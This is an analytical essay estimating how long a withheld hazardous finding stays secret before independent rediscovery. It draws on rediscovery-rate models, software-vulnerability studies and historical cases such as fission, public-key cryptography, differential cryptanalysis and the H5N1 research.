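The laboratory can't observe whether its trick was easy to find, but the fact that it found the trick is evidence that it was. Before anyone looked, a given discovery had a 10% chance of being easy. Easy discoveries account for 550 of the 1,000 finders, so once the laboratory has made a discovery, the chance that it is easy rises to 55%. How the laboratory found the trick is also evidence, since one that turned up in answer to a routine question about metal wear is probably easier than one that took a team four years.

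A long tail can also arise if every discovery starts out equally easy but each finder makes further finders more likely, by dropping a hint or making the subject fashionable. That process can produce exactly the same distribution of counts as a gamma-distributed μ, so we can't distinguish the two from a list of multiples, however long. Li and colleagues describe multiples as "not independent". The difference matters for secrets because a finder who says nothing drops no hints, but doesn't make an easy discovery any harder for others. If hints produced much of the tail, the table overstates how many other people are likely to find a well-kept secret.

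### Counting races between laboratories

The lists start from discoveries already known to be multiples, so they can't show what share of all discoveries have several finders. That takes a complete record, including work that people finished but never published. Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules, comes close to having one. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before a paper appears. The archive hides the entry until about the day of publication, usually two to six months after the upload. If no paper appears within a year, it releases the entry.

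Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the dates to find races. They counted a race when two or more teams had each uploaded the same protein, or a very similar one, before the archive released the first team's version. Both teams had therefore finished the work, and neither could have copied the other's entry. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5%. About half of those projects lost their race, so a rival scooped only about 3% of finished projects.

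Two teams uploaded nearly identical structures of the same complex of two proteins a week apart. A team at Leiden University had collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure first, on 27 March 2013, and the archive released it on 19 June, two months before Leiden's. The Leiden researchers learned of the other team only while a journal was reviewing their manuscript.

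The method can hardly detect gaps longer than a year, because the loser must upload before the winner's release and the archive releases even unpublished entries after a year. The count therefore leaves out teams that would have finished three years later and, in the main analysis, teams that had their data but had not yet uploaded a structure. Hill and Stein studied the latter separately and found that they often changed their projects once the winner's structure was out, and that some used it in their own work. If the winner had kept the structure secret, many of those teams would presumably have finished as planned. So for withheld results, 5% is a minimum, and the true share is probably well above it.

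Hill and Stein also left out ties, including releases less than two weeks apart and papers that a journal published as a pair. That made sense for measuring how much losing hurts a scientist, but it removes some of the clearest multiples.

Their totals allow a rough check on the Poisson model. Three or more teams took part in 5.6% of the races. If every project that didn't lose a race counts as a separate discovery, a single μ of about 0.05 reproduces the number of races but predicts three or more teams in only 1.6% of them. Many entries are follow-up work on proteins already solved, so it may be fairer to count each of the archive's 30,153 groups of similar proteins as one discovery. That raises μ to about 0.11 and the prediction to 3.6%, still below 5.6%. The excess is modest and depends heavily on what counts as a discovery, but it is consistent with the long tails.

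*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, describes other work by Hill and Stein, which scored proteins by how many citations their structures could be expected to earn, based only on what researchers knew beforehand. More teams worked on the more promising proteins, and the busiest group of proteins received almost 50 times as many entries as the median group.

Other counts that Clancy collects are also low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said that this had happened on their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, that implies about 2.5% per project. The share is smaller still for patents. Until 2013 the US patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention.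 Between 1998 and 2014 there were 1,329 decisions in these proceedings and some 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of about 0.02%. The applications had to overlap closely and both owners had to think the dispute worth pursuing, so the rate probably reflects patent law as much as how often inventors duplicate each other's work.

Scientists expect far more competition than there is. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how likely a rival was to scoop them between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 27%, but the rate in the data was 3%. Only 9% of the people they wrote to replied, and those who had lost a race may have been more likely to answer. Still, a gap that wide is reason for caution when a laboratory says it is sure its rivals are about to find the same thing.

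### Famous inventions

The shares are much higher for inventions that turned out to matter. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for rival inventors of each. He found that 105 of them (55%) had more than one person or team behind some version of the idea. In 72 cases (38%), at least two had succeeded or nearly succeeded. He found no clear change in the overall share over the period, and little difference between, say, chemical and electrical inventions. In the Poisson model, a μ of about 0.9 would give 38%, roughly eight to eighteen times the μ that fits the protein races.

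The gap between 55% and 38% comes from what Potter counted. He included workable but unbuilt designs, such as Julius Lillienfeld's 1926 patent for something like a transistor, more than twenty years before Bell Labs had one. He also included serious attempts that took the right approach but failed, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's work on synthetic ammonia. He excluded plain copying where he could detect it. Vulcanised rubber isn't a multiple, for example, because Thomas Hancock developed his process by working backwards from a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Potter generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent, and he describes many of his classifications as judgement calls.

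Failed attempts and designs that were never built also matter when estimating how long a withheld finding will stay secret. Lilienfeld's transistor almost certainly couldn't have worked with the materials of 1926. Several people may likewise have written down a hazardous idea that is harmless until a better material or a cheaper instrument arrives, and then all of them could use it at about the same time.

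Potter suspects that his figures are higher than the others because famous inventions solve problems that many people already wanted to solve. Seven people in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other, and rust was a problem for everyone who used steel. If he is right, the number of people who independently find a dangerous result in a crowded field, where people know what they are looking for, would be closer to the number for stainless steel than for the median protein.

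Clancy also distinguishes ideas that look important beforehand from ideas whose importance only shows afterwards. He thinks few people look for the second kind, and that such an idea could go unfound for a long time if its finder gave up. The lock trick could well be one of these, since a metallurgist might not notice its danger. Potter is less convinced, because his list includes both kinds and still has a high share of multiples. But he admits that the list is only weak evidence, because he hasn't sorted the inventions into the two kinds.

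## From a rediscovery rate to an expected shelf life

A Poisson count gives the expected number of other finders, but not when they will arrive. If the expected number is one, that person may turn up next week or in eighty years, and a laboratory would need very different plans for each case. Estimating when other finders will arrive requires a rediscovery rate.

The *rediscovery rate*, written λ (lambda), is the chance per unit of time that someone else finds the result, given that nobody else has found it yet. Medical statisticians call this quantity a hazard. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) explain in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* that the hazard multiplied by a short period of time is the expected proportion of surviving patients who will die in that period. In our case, secrets take the place of patients and rediscovery takes the place of death. If λ is 0.06 a year,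 the chance of rediscovery in the next month is about 0.5%. Unlike a probability, a rate can be larger than one. A λ of 12 a year means that someone finds the result after a month on average.

Let S(t) be the chance that the first finder is still the only one at time t. Over a short interval Δ, that chance shrinks by the fraction λ(t)Δ, so S(t + Δ) ≈ S(t) × (1 − λ(t)Δ). Repeating this from the day of discovery, with ever shorter intervals, gives

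S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

The integral adds up the rate from time zero to t. The result is the expected number of other finders by time t, which is μ in the Poisson formula, and S(t) is the chance that there are none.

If the rate is constant, the formula becomes S(t) = e^(−λt). The mean shelf life is then 1/λ, and the median is (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.693/λ. The mean is longer because a few secrets last a very long time. The mean is better for adding up the harm that delay averts, while the median is better for a plan that has to work more often than not. With a constant rate, a finding that has stayed secret for ten years will stay secret, on average, for as much longer as a new finding would.

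### Who could look, who does look, and who notices

It is easier to argue about λ in pieces. Let N be the number of parties that could find the result, s the share of them who look in a given year, and p the chance that one attempt succeeds. If each party that looks makes one attempt a year, and p is small, then

λ ≈ N × s × p

Suppose that 400 laboratories and companies have the knowledge and instruments to find the lock trick, that 5% of them study that kind of wear in any year, and that each of those has a 0.3% chance of noticing the trick. That makes 20 attempts a year and a λ of 0.06, so the mean shelf life is about 17 years. The numbers are invented, but someone who knows the field could dispute each one separately.

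N grows when skills or tools spread. It was very small for the graph theorem, because only a small group had the methods to prove it. An open-weight model that could find the lock trick would raise N from a few hundred people to everyone with a suitable computer.

The share who look depends largely on whether people can see that there is a question. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, reports that when researchers learned in 2010 that Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software, exploited a particular kind of flaw, so many of them looked for similar flaws that they essentially wiped out the whole class. Money also encourages people to look. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that people rediscover severe flaws in two web browsers more often than minor ones. Severe flaws earn higher rewards, but they are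 also attractive for other reasons, so the rewards may not fully explain the difference.

Looking in the right place is often not enough to find a flaw. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (Lohn, 2018) considers two extremes, in which someone finds a well-hidden flaw only by examining the exact lines that contain it, but finds an obvious one by examining any part of the same file. Most flaws presumably fall between the two.

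AI systems have the same difficulty. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same twelve pieces of software. Counting each model's results separately, they found 110 flaws that still worked after nine months of updates. In 77 of those cases, at least one other model had inspected the same piece of code by the same stage of its own search but never reported a flaw there. In one case, all six other models had. An estimate of λ based on counting who was looking, and where, would have been much too high.

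Cheaper attempts raise the rate even if the number of searchers stays the same, because each party can try more often. N × s × p then has to be multiplied by the number of attempts each party makes in a year. By Ablon and Bogart's 2017 figures, finding one exploitable flaw took a specialist about a month, or about $17,000 in labour. Kim and colleagues spent $53,500 on running the models and found 146 distinct flaws, at about $370 each. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the second excludes staff and machines and most of the flaws were less serious. But the gap is nearly fifty to one, so Kim and colleagues' figure would still be lower after a large correction.

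More attempts by a weak searcher may add very little, though. GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, found 43 more flaws in the last third of its search, nearly twice as many as in the middle third. Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept submitting reports in the last third but found only one and two more flaws, respectively.

The chance per attempt is also higher when an answer is easy to check. A flaw counted in the test only if it crashed a fresh copy of the machine, so a program could do most of the checking. Someone who suspects the lock trick can try it on their own front door. But a biologist with fifty plausible hypotheses may need months in the laboratory to test each one, so she can have the right one on her list for years without knowing it.

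### The same rate with and without growth

The expected shelf life depends heavily on whether λ stays constant. Ablon and Bogart estimate that outsiders find and disclose 5.7% of a private stockpile of software flaws in a year. A 5.7% chance over one year corresponds to a λ of −ln(1 − 0.057), or about 0.0587 per year. If λ never changes, the median shelf life is 0.693/0.0587, or 11.8 years.

Now suppose that the rate starts at 0.0587 and doubles every d years. Putting λ(t) = 0.0587 × 2^(t/d) into the formula for S(t), and asking when S(t) falls to one half, gives

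median = d × log₂(1 + 0.480 / (0.0587 × d))

where 0.480 is the square of 0.693. With d = 1 the bracket is 9.2 and the median is 3.2 years. With d = 1/3, a doubling every four months, the bracket is about 25.6 and the median is 1.6 years.

| Assumed growth in the rate | Median shelf life | Mean shelf life | Still the only finder after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
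| None | 11.8 years | 17.0 years | 94% | 89% | 75% |
| Doubles every year | 3.2 years | 3.1 years | 92% | 78% | 7% |
| Doubles every four months | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 82% | 17% | practically 0% |

Both growth rates are assumptions chosen to show how the arithmetic behaves, not measurements of how fast rediscovery is speeding up. Neither is obviously unreasonable, because the parts of the rate multiply. If the number of capable parties and the chance per attempt each double every two years, λ doubles every year. Growth also doesn't have to continue forever to produce these medians. In the fastest case, the rate could stop growing after rising about 25-fold without changing the median.

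The three cases are hard to tell apart early on. A laboratory with twenty withheld findings would expect about one rediscovery in the first year at a constant rate, and between three and four if the rate doubled every four months. Luck could easily produce either number. The difference would be clear by the end of the second year, but if the rate had been doubling, others would already have rediscovered most of the findings.

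Growth also makes an error in the starting rate matter less. If the starting rate is ten times lower than 0.0587, the median at a constant rate rises from 11.8 years to 118. With a doubling every four months, it rises only from 1.6 years to 2.6, because the rate makes up a tenfold difference in little more than three doublings. A laboratory that believes the rate is climbing quickly should therefore spend less effort estimating today's rate and more estimating how fast it is climbing.

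Real rediscovery rates probably jump rather than climb smoothly. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for three years. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) recounts that a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm then found it within a few days of each other. At a constant rate of one find every three years, the chance of a second find within five days of the first is about 0.5%. This case is weaker evidence than it seems, because people tend to remember coincidences. Still, something may well have drawn several people's attention to the same code that month.

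### Why old secrets look safer than new ones

Easier findings have higher rediscovery rates, so the average rate among findings that are still secret falls over time even if no finding becomes harder to rediscover. Bartlett and colleagues describe an imaginary trial in which half the untreated patients have a constant hazard of 0.5 and the other half a constant hazard of 0.1. If the patients stand for withheld findings and the hazards for yearly rediscovery rates, the average rate starts at 0.3. After five years, others have found most of the easy half, which now makes up only 12% of the findings still secret, and the average rate has fallen to about 0.15.

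The rate at which outsiders rediscover software flaws seems to fall after the first year. Of 127 flaws that Ablon and Bogart followed, outsiders found and disclosed 26 in the first year, or 20%. They found 10 of the 96 that were still secret and under observation at the start of the second year. The rate stays near 10% in the later years that have enough cases to be informative. Ablon and Bogart treat the rate as constant, and their uncertainty is wide enough to allow this, but they note that the constant-rate curve overestimates how many flaws stay secret through the first two years.

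So a laboratory that has kept a dozen findings secret for years will be too optimistic if it uses that record to plan for a new one. The 5.7% in the worked example has the same weakness, because a stockpile contains old secrets alongside new ones.

A laboratory can reasonably become more confident that a particular finding will stay secret as years pass without a rediscovery, because that is evidence that the finding was hard to reach. This holds only if the laboratory would have heard about a rediscovery, which it would not if the second finder kept quiet.

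The same sorting can hide growth in the rate. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, show that the rate observed in a mixed group can rise more slowly than the rate for any of its members. In one of their examples, finding a barrel of oil took more and more drilling over the previous century, but geologists could have been improving the whole time, because the big, easy fields were found first. Similarly, if a laboratory's old secrets come out at a steady 10% a year, the outside world may still be getting better at finding them.

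### When searchers share their tools

The product N × s × p assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose ten rival companies each have a 10% chance of finding a result within a year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If instead all ten use the same method, which always finds a tenth of such results and never finds the rest, each company still has a 10% chance, but they succeed or fail together. The chance that at least one succeeds is then only 10%, the same as for a single company.

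The outlook is worse for a laboratory that has just found the result by that same method, because its success shows that the method reaches this result, so all ten rivals will have it within the year. Shared tools therefore make rediscovery less likely for a result picked at random, but much more likely for a result that those tools have already produced. Ablon and Bogart make a similar point about software: several people may find even a deeply buried flaw if they all use the same techniques. In both cases, the number of different methods in use is a better guide to λ than the number of companies.

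AI systems seem to have a good deal in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they came from one developer or had the same architecture, and the more accurate models agreed more. However, both papers measured shared mistakes on questions the models were given, not shared discoveries. In the search by Kim and colleagues, the models made 110 finds of 70 distinct flaws, and only 16 of those flaws were found by more than one model. Ten companies with ten models are probably equivalent to fewer than ten independent searchers, but to a good deal more than one.

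### Borrowing a rate

Nobody can measure λ for a finding without precedent, so its finder has to borrow the rate from a class of past findings that seem similar. The choice of class can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation. Software flaws show how much it can matter, even though they are a fairly uniform class and people have timed their rediscovery with some care.

| Source of the borrowed rate | Rate it gives | Median shelf life if constant |
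|---|---|---|
| Private stockpile, typical year (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.7% in a year | 11.8 years |
| Dated flaws from the same stockpile (Ablon and Bogart) | λ = 0.145 | 4.8 years |
| More than 4,300 flaws from several vendors (*Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017)) | 15% to 20% in a year | 3.1 to 4.3 years |
| An industry source's experience (Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*) | mean of about 1 year | 8 months |

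The first two rows come from one collection of flaws. The 5.7% is the share of the stockpile that outsiders had found, taken as the median over the years of the record. That stockpile included flaws that later software revisions had removed and flaws whose fate was unknown. The 0.145 comes from following only the 127 flaws that had a known discovery date and were either still secret or known to outsiders. Neither method is wrong, but the first gives a mean shelf life of 17 years and the second gives 6.9 years.

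A narrower class should fit better, but it leaves fewer cases to learn from. Ablon and Bogart sorted their flaws by type, platform, kind of source code and method of attack, and found no category in which secrets reliably lasted longer. With 127 flaws split so many ways, they would probably have missed a moderate difference. The browser study found significant differences between types of flaw. However, it covered flaws that people report for rewards, which may behave differently from flaws that their finders intend to keep secret.

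The lock trick has no obvious reference class. Thousands of people hunt for software flaws for a living, but hardly anybody studies worn metal in the hope of opening doors, so borrowing the software rate would probably make the trick's shelf life look too short. Journal results about metal wear are closer in subject, but the people who found them wanted to publish. The laboratory could instead estimate N, s and p separately. If each estimate were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, though, λ would be wrong by a factor of 27, and an estimated median of 11.8 years could really be five months or more than three centuries.

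## Secret and delayed research, and when others reached the same result

The closest precedents for a withheld AI finding are results that researchers deliberately withheld, but few have reliable dates for both the first discovery and the second. Cavendish left results unpublished for decades, though apparently not because he feared misuse. Physicists in 1939, government codemakers in the 1970s, and biologists in 2011 and 2013 did fear misuse, and their papers and recollections show who had each result and when.

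### Neutrons from uranium, 1939

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a neutron, an uncharged particle, can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. If this splitting, called fission, also released neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction and perhaps cause an explosion. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions for more than five years, almost alone. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would cable if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning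 that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but not bringing up secrecy.

After weeks without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March *Nature* printed their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just reached the same result and sent it to the *Physical Review* on 16 March. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to hold the papers. The Paris note was already in print, so the finding was no longer secret.

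The two groups worked separately. Szilard wrote to the Paris group about his fears, but Joliot had begun his own fission experiments in late January and didn't need the suggestion. Weart found that only these two groups were looking for the neutrons, though both believed that laboratories everywhere were. The experiment needed a powerful radioactive source, and it wasn't obvious that the neutrons mattered. The two groups still tied because they had started from the same news at the same time.

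Szilard still hoped to hide how many neutrons each fission releases, which helps determine whether a chain reaction can keep going. By early April he and his friends had won over two leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and needed to publish first to raise money for his work. His cable called the proposal reasonable but too late, citing an American news service's February report of the Washington group's work. That report was muddled, and the work concerned a different and harmless effect. *Nature* printed the French estimate on 22 April. The estimate was too high, but it persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

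Physicists withheld more research once the war had begun, with mixed results. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his paper arguing that a nuclear reactor could probably work. By Weart's dates, physicists in France, Germany and the Soviet Union reached the same conclusion between June 1939 and that month, and none of them published it either. In late May Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper that contained the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner hadn't realised it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two physicists at Berkeley who had observed the first step of that route but missed its connection with fission.

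Another result from that spring stayed secret even though a rival tried to find it. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but agreed after the university's senior physicist made the same request. German physicists measured graphite's absorption later in 1940, got it wrong, and gave up on the material. So a capable rival may investigate the same question within months and still fail to find the answer.

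### What the silence gave away

In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything Americans published on fission, and a careful reader abroad could notice the gap in the journals.

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one. He had a personal reason to notice, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had published an important discovery about uranium in the *Physical Review*.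 According to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, their paper drew no public response, although it was of direct interest to hundreds of physicists.

Flerov had learned that a project existed, which isn't the same as rediscovering any of its results. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, Stalin started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943 after prodding from his scientists and intelligence reports about the Anglo-American work. Spies would probably have told him about that work without Flerov. But the journals had been silent for about two years before any reader is known to have inferred the project from their silence, and a physicist with less at stake might have taken longer.

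Szilard had once made a similar inference from much weaker evidence. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris that read "Joliot's experiments secret". Szilard decided that Joliot must be studying fission, which was one reason he wrote to him. He was right, but probably by luck. Joliot began his fission experiments only after the telegram's addressee had left Paris, and Weart couldn't establish what the telegram referred to.

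### Public-key cryptography

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it. Much of the internet's security now depends on this.

James Ellis thought of public-key encryption at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987 and released ten years later, he recalled that it had seemed plainly impossible, even to him, so nobody had a reason to look for it. He changed his mind when he found a wartime Bell Telephone report, by an unknown author, which showed that a listener could help to hide a speaker's words by adding noise to the line. One night in bed he wondered whether the recipient of an ordinary encrypted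 message could also help to hide it, and within a few minutes he had a proof that this was possible. He wrote up the proof in an internal report in January 1970.

James Ellis couldn't find a practical method, and left that to colleagues who were better at mathematics. Cocks (1973) suggested one in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* on 20 November 1973. Malcolm Williamson proposed another in January 1974. He later came up with a neater method for agreeing on a shared key, but didn't write it up until August 1976.

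By then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who worked in the open, had presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976. That November they published a key-agreement method that Ellis describes as identical to Williamson's except for one restriction. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described the method now called RSA, of which Cocks's version is a special case. Outside researchers had therefore reached the general idea after nearly six and a half years, the RSA method after about three years and four months, and Williamson's neater method after between three months and just under three years. The last range is wide because Williamson thought of the method well before he wrote it down.

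The American work was almost certainly independent. Diffie and Hellman didn't know about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, and GCHQ disclosed it only in 1997. There is more reason to question the British discovery than the American one, because the evidence for it is papers that an intelligence agency released two decades after the Americans became famous. But Schneier wrote in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believe the British claims, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted them.

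GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while outsiders took about ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA. The mathematics was just as hard outside GCHQ, but many more people could work on the problem once they knew it existed. In October 1977 Hellman and Ralph Merkle presented another public-key scheme that GCHQ had never thought of, although it proved weak. Diffie and Hellman's first paper was what Whitty calls an unlocking idea. Once such an idea is published, a laboratory keeping a practical method secret may have less than a year before others find it.

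### A method for attacking ciphers

In the early 1970s a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The team already knew a powerful general method for attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and designed DES to resist it. Coppersmith, a member of the team, writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that they knew the method by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, the team agreed to keep the design principles of DES secret, because publishing them would have revealed the method and weakened the US advantage over other countries in cryptography.

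Outsiders discovered differential cryptanalysis in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to attack FEAL, a Japanese cipher. That year Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, in Israel, also began working on the method. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES at a conference in 1989 but didn't explain how it worked. In 1990 Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on FEAL. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990), a report dated 19 July, also described it. The interval between the secret discovery and the outside one was about fourteen years if den Boer's partial discovery counts and sixteen if it doesn't.

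Shamir is also the S in RSA, so he helped rediscover two of the best-known secrets in cryptography. Perhaps only a few outsiders could have made either discovery.

Biham and Shamir called their own work a rediscovery. In the preface to *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), they say that FEAL prompted the first version of their attack, which makes a leak from IBM unlikely. But the whole of DES was public, and they found that almost any change to its structure made it much weaker, which suggests that its designers had been guarding against something. IBM's silence had for years led people to suspect, wrongly, that DES contained a deliberate weakness. Coppersmith wrote his 1994 paper partly to tell them that IBM had been hiding a strength.

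DES may have helped to hide differential cryptanalysis, the method it was built to resist. Anyone who tried something like it on DES in 1980 would have got poor results and might well have moved on. FEAL had no such protection, so outsiders who tried the method on it could succeed. If this is right, a new and weaker cipher made each attempt more likely to succeed, which would help explain why several people found the method within two years, after more than a decade without any sign of it.

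It is also unclear whether IBM was the only early discoverer of the method. The NSA knew enough by the mid-1970s to see why publication mattered. If it had found the method independently, IBM was the only group that had it for much less than fourteen years, and the NSA may even have had it before IBM started.

### Two bird flu studies

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a scientific meeting that he had made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* dates the public concern from that talk. Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had reached a similar result. By autumn Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka had submitted one to *Nature*.

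In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the two papers without the details that someone could misuse. The recommendation wasn't binding, but the journals held the papers back (CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*). They had agreed in principle to cut the details if the government set up a way to share them with researchers who needed them. Officials decided that sharing the details with vetted experts would be too difficult, so the board had to choose between full publication and none. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported board member Michael Osterholm's complaint that this merely "kicked the can down the road".

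On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its advice. It backed Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, with some changes. In April, about four months after the first recommendation, the government agreed to publication (HealthDay, 2012), and both papers later came out in full. Both laboratories already had their results when the argument began, so rediscovery played no part in the outcome.

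The public record doesn't show which laboratory finished first or by how much. They worked separately, though the same American agency funded both. The board's different votes suggest that the two results differed in their potential for misuse. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) notes that both laboratories used well-known techniques, and that others around the world would probably consider similar experiments.

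Even a successful redaction would have revealed that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, which had been an open question until 2011. The board wanted the redacted papers to include this finding so that health officials could prepare, but other laboratories would also have learned from it that the search was worth starting.

### A toxin sequence

In October 2013 researchers at California's public health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in about forty years. It came from bacteria in a baby with botulism, and their tests suggested that existing antitoxins wouldn't work against it. After consulting several federal agencies, they published the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence. Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery* reported that the journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin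 existed. Fouchier, who had recently faced calls to withhold details of his own research, asked why they hadn't waited for the antitoxin and published everything together.

Government scientists published the sequence on 11 December 2014, about fourteen months after the announcement. The Californian department had passed the strain to approved laboratories under federal rules but withheld the sequence, so the scientists had to work it out again. Because they used the same strain, this wasn't an independent discovery. An independent finder would have needed the bacterium from another patient or from nature, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

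The hazard was much smaller than the toxin's discoverers had believed. In June 2015 researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin reported that the antitoxin in the national stockpile works against the toxin, a hybrid of two known types. Susan Maslanka, who led the work, guessed that the Californians had used an older and weaker antitoxin (CIDRAP). Specialists were still divided over whether to call the toxin a new type, according to the commentary *Is the scare of the new botulinum serotype over?* (2016).

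Merton had pointed out that a second discovery confirms the first. Here, other laboratories could have checked the alarm much sooner with access to the material. GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reports that the CDC waited two years for the strain, then soon found that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the NSABB, praised the California researchers for taking the risk seriously but thought they could have shared both the strain and the sequence in confidence from the start.

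### Comparing the intervals

| Result | First finder | Next finder | Interval | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission | Paris, by mid-March 1939 | Columbia, by mid-March 1939 | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | Yes |
| RSA method | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | Yes |
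| Key agreement | Williamson, 1974 to 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months to nearly 3 years | Yes |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Partly in 1988, fully in 1990 | 14 to 16 years | Yes, though the design of DES held a clue |
| H5N1 transmissibility | One of two laboratories, by autumn 2011 | The other, by autumn 2011 | Probably months | Yes, with similar techniques |
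| Botulinum toxin sequence | California, by 2013 | Federal scientists, December 2014 | About 14 months from announcement | No, same strain |

Rare equipment doesn't seem to have kept any of these results secret for long. Finding the fission neutrons took a strong radioactive source, and the flu studies needed high-security laboratories, yet each result was found twice at almost the same time. The results that stayed secret for years needed little more than mathematics and an ordinary computer. But people build expensive laboratories to answer questions they already think are important, so several groups in a field with rare equipment tend to be asking the same question. A result that needs a rare instrument and answers a question nobody else has thought of might stay secret longest. The botulinum strain is the closest example of scarcity protecting a result, but other laboratories got the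 strain from its first finder, so that protection was never properly tested.

The number of competing groups is also a poor guide to how long a finding stays secret. Two groups were enough to end the fission secret at once, but researchers in a large, active field studied DES for more than a decade without publishing differential cryptanalysis.

It mattered more whether others could see the question and had a workable way to approach it. Every nuclear physicist heard about fission within weeks, and asking about neutrons was a natural next step, although few took it. Szilard had worked on chain reactions for more than five years before that news, and nobody competed with him. Few people outside GCHQ could have been looking for public-key encryption, because it seemed impossible. Researchers who wanted to break DES could see the question, but DES was a poor starting point for answering it.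 In the rate λ ≈ N × s × p, the news about fission raised s, the share of capable people who look, and FEAL raised p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Both changed quickly, so an estimate of the rate made a year earlier would have been badly wrong.

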